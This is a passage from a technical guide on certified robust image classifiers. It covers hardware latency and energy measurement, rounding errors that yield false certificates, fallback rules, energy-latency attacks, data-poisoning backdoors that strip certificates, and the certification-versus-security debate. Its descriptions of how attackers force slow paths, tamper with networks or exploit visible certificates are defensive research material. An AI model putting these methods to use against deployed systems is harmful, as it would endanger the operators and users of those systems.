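5. **Read what the stated probability refers to.** If it refers to the random noise drawn for one image, the guarantee is pointwise. If it refers to a random choice of image, the guarantee is marginal, and the operator should ask for the error rate among approved images and within each class. The accuracy figures also have to come from the failure rate and radius that the live system will use. RRISE's headline comparison, at a 25% failure rate and a radius of 0, would tell the operator little about a system that needs 0.1% and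 0.5.

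## Measuring latency and energy on the target hardware

The plans for the bus barrier assume that one pass takes 5 to 7 milliseconds and that the board draws 15 watts. Both figures depend on the network, the board and the software, so the operator has to measure them on the device that will go into service.

### A measurement procedure

1. **Fix the configuration.** Use the network, number format, software versions and power mode of the final system. For a Lipschitz network, convert the weights and store them first. Otherwise, as Brau and colleagues point out, the conversion runs again on every pass.
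2. **Warm up.** Run the classifier for several minutes and discard these times. The first passes are slow because the program is still loading weights and choosing routines, and a small board may slow down again once it gets hot.
3. **Use the batch size of the live system.** If a camera needs an answer for each frame, that is one image. A voting classifier can still process several copies of that image together.
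4. **Time the whole path.** Start the clock when the image arrives and stop it when the answer is ready. Include decoding, resizing, drawing noise or applying masks, and computing the certificate. A program usually hands work to a graphics processor without waiting for the result, so the timing code has to wait before it stops the clock.
5. **Report the slow cases.** Time at least 10,000 images and give the median, the time within which 99.9% finish, and the maximum. Include attacked images that force the longest computation.
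6. **Measure power at the board's supply.** Record the draw while the classifier is working and while it is idle.
7. **Repeat the test.** Do about ten runs and report how much they differ.

If late answers occur independently, a tester needs to run about 3,000 images in a row without a late answer to show, with 95% confidence, that at most one answer in 1,000 will be late.

In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) followed much of this procedure on a small specialised chip, processing one input at a time, reading the power 1,000 times a second, measuring the idle draw and averaging ten runs. The main latency figures leave out data transfer and preparation, which made up 11% to 17% of the total time.

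Infrequent power readings can miss a short computation. *Deep Learning Inference Frameworks Benchmark* (2022) reports power from readings taken three seconds apart, and a classifier could run 600 passes of 5 milliseconds each in that time. Such readings still give a good average if the classifier runs continuously for several minutes. But the paper's readings cover only the graphics card.

Idle power can determine whether a design meets its energy limit. Certifying an image at the barrier typically takes 55 milliseconds and 0.83 joules. If the board draws 5 watts for the other 45 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle, the total is 1.05 joules, slightly over the limit of 1 joule.

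### Throughput, latency and operation counts

Larger batches raise throughput but make each image wait longer. On a workstation graphics card, Xiang and colleagues ran the undefended ViT-B transformer at 113 images a second when processing one image at a time, 191 in batches of 4 and 200 in batches of 32. At those rates, a batch of 4 takes 21 milliseconds and a batch of 32 takes 160. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 32 therefore raises throughput by only 5%, while each batch takes almost eight times as long.

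PatchCleanser hardly benefits from batching images. Its throughput rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 images a second, probably because the masked copies of a single image already keep the card busy.

Other measurements on the same card show that the number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to latency. The PatchCURE versions in the table use 32-pixel strips and run the first k layers once.

| Model | Operations per image, billions | Time for a single image |
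|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 4.1 | 11.8 ms |
| ViT-B, undefended | 17.6 | 7.5 ms |
| PatchCURE, k = 12 | 17.6 | 10.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, k = 6 | 76.3 | 32.4 ms |
| PatchCURE, k = 3 | 101.8 | 44.1 ms |
| PatchCURE, k = 0 | 92.0 | 54.3 ms |
| Smoothed ViT, accurate setting | 920.8 | 1,577 ms |
| PatchCleanser, accurate setting | 1,205 | 461 ms |

ResNet-50 needs less than a quarter of ViT-B's arithmetic but takes 57% longer to process a single image. ResNet-50 has many small layers, which have to run in order. With only one image, each layer probably finishes so quickly that the card spends much of its time starting the next. In batches, each layer has more work to do, and ResNet-50 is faster, processing 296 images a second to ViT-B's 192.

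Memory use can also affect speed. Smoothed ViT needs less arithmetic than PatchCleanser but takes more than three times as long. It uses 345 megabytes of memory, compared with 2,303 for PatchCleanser, which suggests that it processes fewer copies at once.

PatchCURE with k = 6 had enough throughput for 30 images a second, but its latency leaves less than a millisecond before the next frame. If the answer is needed by then, a delay of one millisecond would make it late.

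Small differences between published times may not be meaningful. PatchCURE with k = 12 was 2% slower than ViT-B on single images in the batch-size test, but 37% slower in the latency test. The batch-size test includes the time to load the images, which may hide part of the difference. An operator choosing between two similar models should run both tests on the intended device.

### Certifying on a Jetson and a Raspberry Pi

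A large graphics processor can run many noisy copies of an image at once. A single 32 by 32 image uses only a small part of an A100, which has 6,912 arithmetic cores. Additional copies use idle cores and take little extra time until the processor reaches capacity. The processor also reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch instead of once per copy.

A small device can process far fewer copies at once, and the rest have to wait. The Jetson Orin Nano has 1,024 GPU cores and about 7.4 gigabytes of memory, which the GPU shares with the rest of the system. In the tests below, the Raspberry Pi 4 ran the network on only its four CPU cores.

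*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* gives average times for certifying one CIFAR-10 image on these devices. Standard smoothing used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are small networks designed for devices like these. The values in the energy column are calculated, not measured, using an assumed draw of 10 watts for each board.

| Device and network | Standard smoothing | Average per copy | Calculated energy, standard smoothing | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (guarantee in doubt) |
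|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.92 ms | 918 J | 2.8 s |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.33 ms | 333 J | 1.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms | 6,909 J | 1.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 2.4 ms | 2,402 J | 0.9 s |

The networks in these tests weren't trained with noise, so standard smoothing would certify very few images with them. The timings still apply to networks that were, because training with noise doesn't change how long a forward pass takes.

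The Jetson took 92 seconds to process 100,000 copies, so it almost certainly processed some of them together. A single image took almost 12 milliseconds with ResNet-50 on a much faster card, and at that speed 100,000 separate passes would take about 20 minutes. The Jetson ran ResNet-110, which has more than twice as many layers. Multiplying the time for one pass by the number of copies can therefore greatly overestimate the time for a certificate, so the operator should time the whole certificate.

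Laplace-Bridged Smoothing is up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing in these tests, but it lacks standard smoothing's guarantee. In the time Laplace-Bridged Smoothing takes, standard smoothing could run about 3,000 noisy copies of an image through ResNet-110 on the Jetson, or about 200 through SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi. With networks trained on noisy images and σ = 0.5, those counts are enough to certify radii of up to 1.4 and 0.9, respectively.

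The calculated energy is proportional to the assumed power. The ResNet-110 certificate on the Jetson would use 643 joules at 7 watts and 1,377 joules at 15 watts. A 50-watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, enough for 196 certificates at 918 joules each.

A faster processor doesn't necessarily use less energy. The A100 certifies the same kind of image in about a tenth of the time, but at its rated maximum of 400 watts it would use 3,920 joules.

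### What energy studies have measured

There appear to be no published measurements of the energy a certified image classifier uses per image. Research on defences for small devices is also scarce. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on the security of AI models that run on the user's device. About a third of the papers on attacks concern adversarial attacks, but the review found no paper on defending against them.

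Kaczmarek measured the energy use of a defence that provides no certificate. The network was used to detect faults in simulated data from a lunar rover, and it ran on a chip that uses power mainly when its artificial neurons fire. The full defence reduced the success rate of one attack from 82% to 19%. It also reduced energy use from 48.2 to 45.1 microjoules per input, because fewer neurons fired. An ordinary graphics processor is unlikely to save energy this way, because it usually does the same arithmetic whatever the neurons' values.

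These figures also depend on which parts of the system the meter covers. An energy of 45.1 microjoules over 1.2 milliseconds averages only 38 milliwatts, so the measurement can't include the host computer and probably leaves out the board's idle draw.

Studies of uncertified models suggest that ensembling raises energy use more reliably than accuracy. *The More the Merrier?* (2024) reports 478 joules for ensembles of two models, 765 for three and 1,048 for four, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Its ensembles combined simple classifiers, such as decision trees, rather than image networks. *The Environmental Impact of Ensemble Techniques in Recommender Systems* (2025) found that ensembles used more energy for marginal gains on its larger datasets.

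Enlarging a single network also has diminishing returns. Among the image classifiers in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024), the first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to about 80%, and further increases added much less.

Operators cannot use any of these studies to predict the joules per certificate on a particular board. The results suggest that operators should measure the energy each added network uses and compare it with the gain in certified accuracy.

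### Faster passes with lower precision

Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Smaller formats take less memory and often less time and energy. *Hardware-Software Codesign of Accurate, Multiplier-free Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that an ensemble of low-precision networks was more accurate than one floating-point network and still used less energy.

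Randomized smoothing works with any network, including low-precision ones. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version that uses only whole numbers, including for the noise. This version had similar certified accuracy to the 32-bit one.

On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-20 and 100,000 copies of the image took 55.8 seconds with 8-bit numbers and 194.4 seconds with 32-bit numbers. On an iPhone 11, the 32-bit version took more than eight minutes per image. The 8-bit version was also several times as fast on the phone, but still far too slow for live video.

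These times can't include drawing fresh noise by the method that Lin and colleagues used in training. Drawing noise for one batch of 256 images took them more than three minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per image, so they drew it in advance and reused it. At that speed, drawing noise for 100,000 copies would take almost 20 hours. A lookup table of probabilities should be much faster, but a live system needs unpredictable noise for every image, so its timing has to include drawing that noise.

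The proof for whole-number noise also has a small gap. It assumes the noise has the same distribution in every direction, which is exactly true only for continuous noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical size of 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, so the difference from continuous noise is probably tiny, but a strict guarantee would require a bound on it.

### How rounding can make a certificate false

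Most certificates assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Rounding can affect both the program that computes the certificate and the network itself.

Errors in the certifying program can be severe. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier program that computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 for a network with very small weights. A bound of 0 means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the program could certify any radius. The paper's own program computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It found a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² for the same network.

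*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that exploited rounding to change a classifier's answer inside its certified radius. It recommends rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range wide enough to include the exact value.

*Errors in the network* remain even if the certifying program is exact. A Lipschitz certificate assumes that a tiny change to the image causes only a tiny change in the scores. But two almost identical images can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, and their scores then differ by a fixed amount, a jump that no Lipschitz bound covers.

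In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from the program with the machine-checked proof. For ordinary 32-bit networks, the search found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and found none for any test image at the usual radii.

The results were worse when Murray tampered with the networks. Murray added a constant, between one and four million depending on the network, to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but 32-bit arithmetic loses digits. A network for handwritten digits kept 98.3% accuracy, and 9,549 of the 10,000 test images still received certificates, at least 24 of them false. On CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. An operator who downloads a network from an untrusted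 source therefore can't rely on a certificate computed without accounting for rounding.

Murray's remedy subtracts a rounding allowance from the gap between the two highest scores. For a 1-Lipschitz network with gap g, the certified radius becomes

r = (g − E)/√2,

where E is an upper limit on the combined rounding error in the gap at the received image and at any other image within the radius. If g = 0.30 and E = 0.02, the radius falls from 0.21 to 0.20.

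The table shows how the allowance affects the certified accuracy of 32-bit networks. In tests before deployment, Murray can reduce the allowance by also running each image in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Test set | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
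| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have many values and the radius is small, so the allowance is large compared with the gap the radius requires. The network for handwritten characters has the same architecture but loses less than one point.

With 64-bit numbers, Murray's method lost no certificates to the allowance for rounding error, but with 16-bit numbers it certified nothing. A 16-bit operation can have a relative error of 1/2,048, and the first layer for CIFAR-10 adds up 3,072 terms. In the worst case the errors add up to 3,072/2,048 = 1.5 times the size of the terms, so the bound is useless. This shows only that the method can't prove 16-bit certificates true, not that they are usually false.

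The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after a setup that takes from a few seconds to about three minutes per network. Murray's theory has machine-checked proofs, but the program that applies it does not. It also covers only simple networks without convolutions, so it doesn't show whether LipNeXt's certificates hold in the compact number format that makes the model fast.

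Smoothing and masking also have rounding problems. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which ordinary smoothing produces wrong certificates, and proposes a sound version. After rounding, the sum of a pixel value and its noise can keep traces of the original value. A classifier could use these traces to tell apart noisy copies that the proof treats as indistinguishable, although a network trained on photographs is unlikely to do this by accident.

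Double masking compares only labels, so rounding matters only when two scores are nearly tied. But its proof assumes that identical masked images always get the same label. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. This can change the scores slightly and so change the label in a near tie. The operator should therefore use the same batch sizes and software in testing as in deployment.

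### A reporting template

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Name, version, source of the weights, number format |
| Guarantee | Threat model; radius or patch size; pointwise or marginal; permitted error rate |
| Rounding | How the certificate allows for it, or "not covered" |
| Accuracy | Clean and certified accuracy of this exact version; abstention rate; number and source of test images |
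| Device | Board, memory, power mode, cooling, room temperature |
| Software | Versions of the operating system, drivers and machine-learning library |
| Load | Images per batch; copies per image; copies processed together; other programs running |
| Passes per image | Median and maximum, separately for labelling and certifying |
| What the timing includes | Image loading, resizing, noise or masks, data transfer, certificate |
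| Latency | Length of warm-up; number of images; median, 99.9% and maximum times, for clean and attacked images |
| Throughput | Images per second at the batch size used in service |
| Memory | Highest use during the test |
| Power | Meter and its position; readings per second; idle and working draw |
| Energy | Joules per image at the planned frame rate, with and without idle power; "measured" or "calculated" |
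| Repeats | Number of runs and the spread between them |

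## Building a certified classifier into an image-recognition system

Even a classifier that meets its limits on time and energy will leave some images uncertified, and the rest of the system needs a rule for handling them. An attacker who can't change a certified answer can often still remove its certificate, so the rule also has to work when no image is certified.

### Handling uncertified images

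*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) divides the possible responses into two groups. Some keep the system answering, but less reliably, for example by using a simpler model or a fixed rule. Others preserve reliability but make the system slower or more expensive, or sometimes leave it without an answer.

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
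|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | Sorting photographs, advising a trained user | Most warnings concern correct answers |
| Abstain and take a safe default action | Barriers, door locks | An attacker can keep the system shut |
| Ask a person | Rare cases that can wait | A few people can't handle a flood of requests |
| Take another image | Moving objects, changing light | A sticker appears in every image |
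| Run a slower method | Archives, decisions without a deadline | An attacker can trigger it repeatedly |

If the system gives a warning whenever an answer lacks a certificate, people may soon ignore the warnings because most would be false alarms. The PatchCURE version suggested for the bus barrier had 96.8% clean accuracy and 70.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At most 29.7% of the images therefore lacked a certificate, and 26.5% were classified correctly without one. At these rates, at least 89% of the warnings would concern correct answers when nobody is attacking.

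Abstaining requires a default action that is safe. A car that stops whenever it can't certify an image may cause a collision.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If 1,000 vehicles a day use the barrier and 2% of them need the attendant for 30 seconds each, the attendant has ten minutes of work a day. If an attacker or a dirty lens causes every vehicle to need the attendant, that rises to more than eight hours.

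If the system takes another image instead, it should limit the number of attempts and then switch to another response.

### The cost of a two-stage design

Suppose a single-pass test settles half the images and the rest need 2,000 more passes. The average cost is

1 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,001 passes,

but the slowest images take 2,001. In general, the average is the cost of the quick test plus the cost of the slow method multiplied by the share of images that need it.

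At 0.1 milliseconds per pass, this design averages 100 milliseconds per image, but half the images take 200 milliseconds. If every answer is due within 100 milliseconds, the operator needs hardware twice as fast, and that hardware could run the slow method on every image in time. The quick test still halves the average energy use, and it suits processing an archive, where only the total time matters.

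Both stages must certify the same classifier. If the quick test and the slow method certify labels from different networks, the design is a cascade, which Mangal and colleagues showed can issue false certificates. A safe design takes every label from one network and uses the second stage only to look for a tighter proof. For example, it could try interval bounds first and compute linear bounds for the same network if those fail. ProxC's fallback mode also has two stages, but Zargarbashi and colleagues claim only a marginal guarantee for it.

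### How an attacker triggers the slow path

A quick test usually accepts an image if a number, such as the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, is high enough. An attacker can adjust the pixels to lower that number without having to change the label.

An attack increases the average work most when few images normally take the slow path. It can only double the work if half the images already do, but if 5% do, it can raise the average twentyfold from 101 passes per image. In the 5% case, with the barrier's 15-watt board taking 5 milliseconds per pass, a 50-watt-hour battery would last for about 23,800 ordinary images but only 1,200 attacked ones.

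Researchers call such attacks latency or energy attacks. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), attackers can adapt many existing methods for causing misclassification by changing the goal of the search. The survey lists several attacks on early-exit networks, which stop computing once an intermediate layer's confidence score is high enough.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. When the network was split between a small device and a server, the attack sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images to the server and raised the average latency from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. Some vision transformers normally skip unimportant regions of an image, and another attack pushed these towards their maximum computation with a patch covering 2% of the image.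 In one study of ordinary image classifiers, however, attacks raised energy use by at most about 3%.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the closest parallel to a two-stage certified classifier. In this system, a small network on a device answers in 1.3 milliseconds if it is confident. Otherwise it passes the image to a larger network on a shared server, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attack changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%.

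The attacker sends no more images than usual, so limiting the request rate doesn't help. The server can process about 36 images a second. If all users together submit 50 images a second, the server reaches capacity once about half of those images come from attackers. In a simulation based on measured processing times, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users rose more than tenfold, although the increase depends on how busy the server already was.

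The response time can also reveal which path an image took. The attacker could then try random changes until one triggers the slow path, without knowing anything about the network. A system can hide this difference by returning every answer after the same delay.

These attacks may be harder to carry out in front of a camera. The GateDrain experiments changed digital images directly and didn't test whether the changes still work when photographed. The 2026 survey describes an independent test in which four latency attacks on object detectors failed to transfer between model versions or sizes. But it also reports that a projector attack slowed a driving system's object detection and tracking to an average of 2.5 seconds.

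### When a slowdown misses the deadline

A slower stage doesn't always make the answer late. Suppose the whole system normally takes time T, the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it, and the deadline is D. The survey gives the condition for missing the deadline as

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f,

where A is the factor by which the attack slows that stage.

At the bus barrier, PatchCURE normally takes the equivalent of 4.3 passes to label an image. At 7 milliseconds per pass, that is 30 milliseconds, and preparing the image takes another 10. An attacker would have to triple the labelling time to delay an answer past the 100-millisecond deadline. Labelling takes at most 11 passes, or 2.6 times the normal time, so every answer still arrives on time.

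### Limiting the work

An attacker can't slow down a classifier that does the same amount of computation for every image, but can still make it abstain. Examples are a single-pass Lipschitz network and randomized smoothing with exactly 2,000 passes per image.

A classifier whose computation varies between inputs needs a limit on passes or time, after which it abstains. The limit has to apply before the heavy computation begins. For example, if a frame contains 50 possible traffic signs, reporting only the 10 largest saves time if the system selects them before running the classifier.

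A shared server also needs a limit for each camera, so that an attack on one doesn't delay the others. If anyone can submit images, an attacker can get around these limits with many accounts. In the GateDrain experiments, Gu and colleagues added a total limit for all users who hadn't logged in. This cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%. Rejected requests got the small network's answer instead, which lowered accuracy across all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

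As a substitute, the researchers tried twelve kinds of image filtering, including JPEG compression and added noise, but an attacker who took the filter into account defeated all of them.

### Backdoors that remove certificates

An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't have to alter each image so carefully. Lorenz and colleagues added images with a small white square in the corner and random labels to a training set of handwritten digits, increasing its size by 1%. They then trained a network for certification as usual. For changes of up to 0.02 per pixel value, the network still certified 97.2% of ordinary test images, but only 33.8% of those with the square.

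The operator's tests would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a square in the image, because the test images don't contain the square. An attacker could later put the square on an object and force the system into its fallback. The operator therefore has to control where the training data and the finished network come from, even if the certificates are mathematically sound.

### The argument that certification is not yet security

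In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They accept the mathematics but object to what people conclude from it.

The certified radius is the distance to the nearest possible attack, as papers often describe it, only if the current label is right. If an attacker has already moved the image across a class boundary, the radius measures a distance back towards the correct answer.

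Another weakness is the threat model, because an attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows that images can look natural after changes far larger than the certified limit and still receive certificates for wrong labels. Tampering with the training data can also lead a network to certify wrong labels. When Lorenz and colleagues trained their network to resist changes of 0.05 per pixel value, it certified 93.6% of the images with the white square, although accuracy on such images averaged only 8.8% across their settings.

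Cullen and colleagues also worry about how people will respond to the word "guarantee". An operator who believes a model is certified against attack may drop other protections, creating "security theater".

### What a visible certificate reveals

An attacker can use certificates to search more efficiently for small changes that cause a wrong label. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.5. No smaller change can alter the label, so the attacker starts with a larger one. If a change of size 2.0 produces a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.4, the attacker can move almost 0.4 back towards the original and be sure that the label stays wrong. This reduces the change to about 1.6 and makes it harder to notice.

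*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack of this kind. The attack produced minimum-size adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the image by more than 10%. The paper concludes that operators should keep both certificates and class scores confidential.

Hiding the certificates does little against the attacker in these experiments, who could already calculate the network's gradients, because anyone with a copy of the network can also compute its certificates. Hiding them makes more sense when the attacker can only send images and read the replies. In either case, the attack finds changes outside the certified radius, so it doesn't break any certificate.

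### Replies in favour of worst-case guarantees

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that partial protection may not be better than none, because a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. They respond to the view that certification is still a tool for experts, who understand its limits, by saying that experts' results reach managers and customers who may not understand them.

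Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a stronger defence of certificates, although they don't present it as a reply to the position paper. If a live certificate holds at the required radius, the system can use the answer whether or not someone altered the image within that radius. *Breaking certified defenses* acknowledges that its attack doesn't invalidate the certificates. A correctly proved worst-case guarantee also remains valid when better attacks are developed.

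The disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within the limit and whether operators remember it exists. At the bus barrier, the certificate covers single stickers within the size limit, but it doesn't make the barrier secure, because a driver could follow a bus through. The certificate is worth having if stickers are a likely attack and the operator guards against the other ways through separately.

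### When the images change

Certified accuracy measured before deployment can go out of date even without an attack, for example because of rain, a moved camera or a new bus design. Lorenz and colleagues point out that live certificates avoid this problem because the system computes each one for the image it has just received. A change in the images doesn't invalidate these proofs, but it may make the system abstain more often.

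The share of images that receive a certificate is easy to monitor because it doesn't require true labels. Suppose the system normally certifies 70% of vehicles and the operator counts one image from each of 1,000 vehicles. Chance moves the result by about 3 points either way, so a fall to 60% is a clear warning. The cause could be a dirty lens or an attack, and the operator has to look at the images to find out which.

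A steady certification rate doesn't show that the answers are still correct, so the operator also needs to label a sample of images from time to time. Methods with marginal guarantees also need new calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that these must not come from the training data.

### Recertifying after an update

Changing the weights, number format or resizing program can invalidate earlier certificates, even if clean accuracy stays the same. For a Lipschitz network, the operator recalculates the bound from the new weights and runs the test images again. For smoothing, the operator has to collect new votes or measure how often the old and new networks disagree. Certifying 1,000 test images takes about 50 minutes with PatchCleanser, at almost 3 seconds per image, and 33 hours with smoothing, at 100,000 passes per image and 1.2 milliseconds per pass.

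Comparing the versions image by image reveals smaller differences than comparing their certified accuracies. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the old version correctly certifies 40 that the new one doesn't, and the new one correctly certifies 20 that the old one doesn't. Certified accuracy has fallen by 2 points, which is less than the margin of error of either measurement. But if the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time.

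The operator should keep the old version ready until the new one has passed testing. Anyone who tries many versions on the same images should use new images for the final test, since the best version may have scored well by chance.

### The everyday loss of accuracy

Attacks may be rare, but users bear the loss of clean accuracy every day. On ImageNet, an undefended ViT-B labels 83.7% of images correctly. If an attack always fools it and all errors matter equally, a certified classifier makes fewer errors only when the share of attacked images exceeds

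loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + certified accuracy).

| Classifier | Attack | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, accurate setting | 32-pixel patch | 82.5% | 61.1% | 1.9% |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, k = 6 | 32-pixel patch | 81.8% | 47.5% | 3.8% |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, k = 12 | 32-pixel patch | 78.3% | 44.2% | 10.9% |
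| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ℓ2 radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 39.3% |

Almost two images in five would have to be attacked before the LipNeXt model's protection made up for its errors on ordinary images. This break-even share of attacked images is much lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the share for PatchCURE with k = 6 falls from 3.8% to 0.04%.

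The operator can also limit certification to the decisions that need it. The bus barrier requires a certificate only for "bus". It could also be set to open only if an ordinary, more accurate network also classifies the image as a bus. This extra check can only make the barrier open less often, so it doesn't weaken the protection against false openings. However, an attacker could keep a real bus out by fooling the ordinary network.

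### Documented use

Published results for certified classifiers come mainly from standard test sets. In 2025 Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification research had remained at low technology readiness levels. Lorenz and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that use certificates, a self-driving car and an app store's malware scanner.

Neither paper documents a certified image classifier being used in vehicles, medicine, face recognition or aviation. But neither surveyed products, so a company could be using one without having published anything about it. A buyer in these fields should ask the supplier for test results from the intended setting, because accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on X-rays or images from runway cameras.

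### Law and technical standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The Act classes some uses of face recognition and many medical devices as high-risk. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and the article doesn't require a mathematical certificate or a minimum certified accuracy. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own approval laws.

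Most of these requirements don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the deadline for one group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is now August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged.

Cullen and colleagues point to two technical standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Both treat security as continuous monitoring and assessment, so a single test before launch isn't enough. Cullen and colleagues suggest that recording certificates may be enough to audit a small organisation, but that larger ones need a fuller analysis. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals more directly with certification and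 describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness.

Certified accuracy can serve as evidence of robustness if the operator states the threat model and the exact version of the classifier tested. The operator also needs evidence about the training data, ordinary errors and what happens when the classifier abstains.
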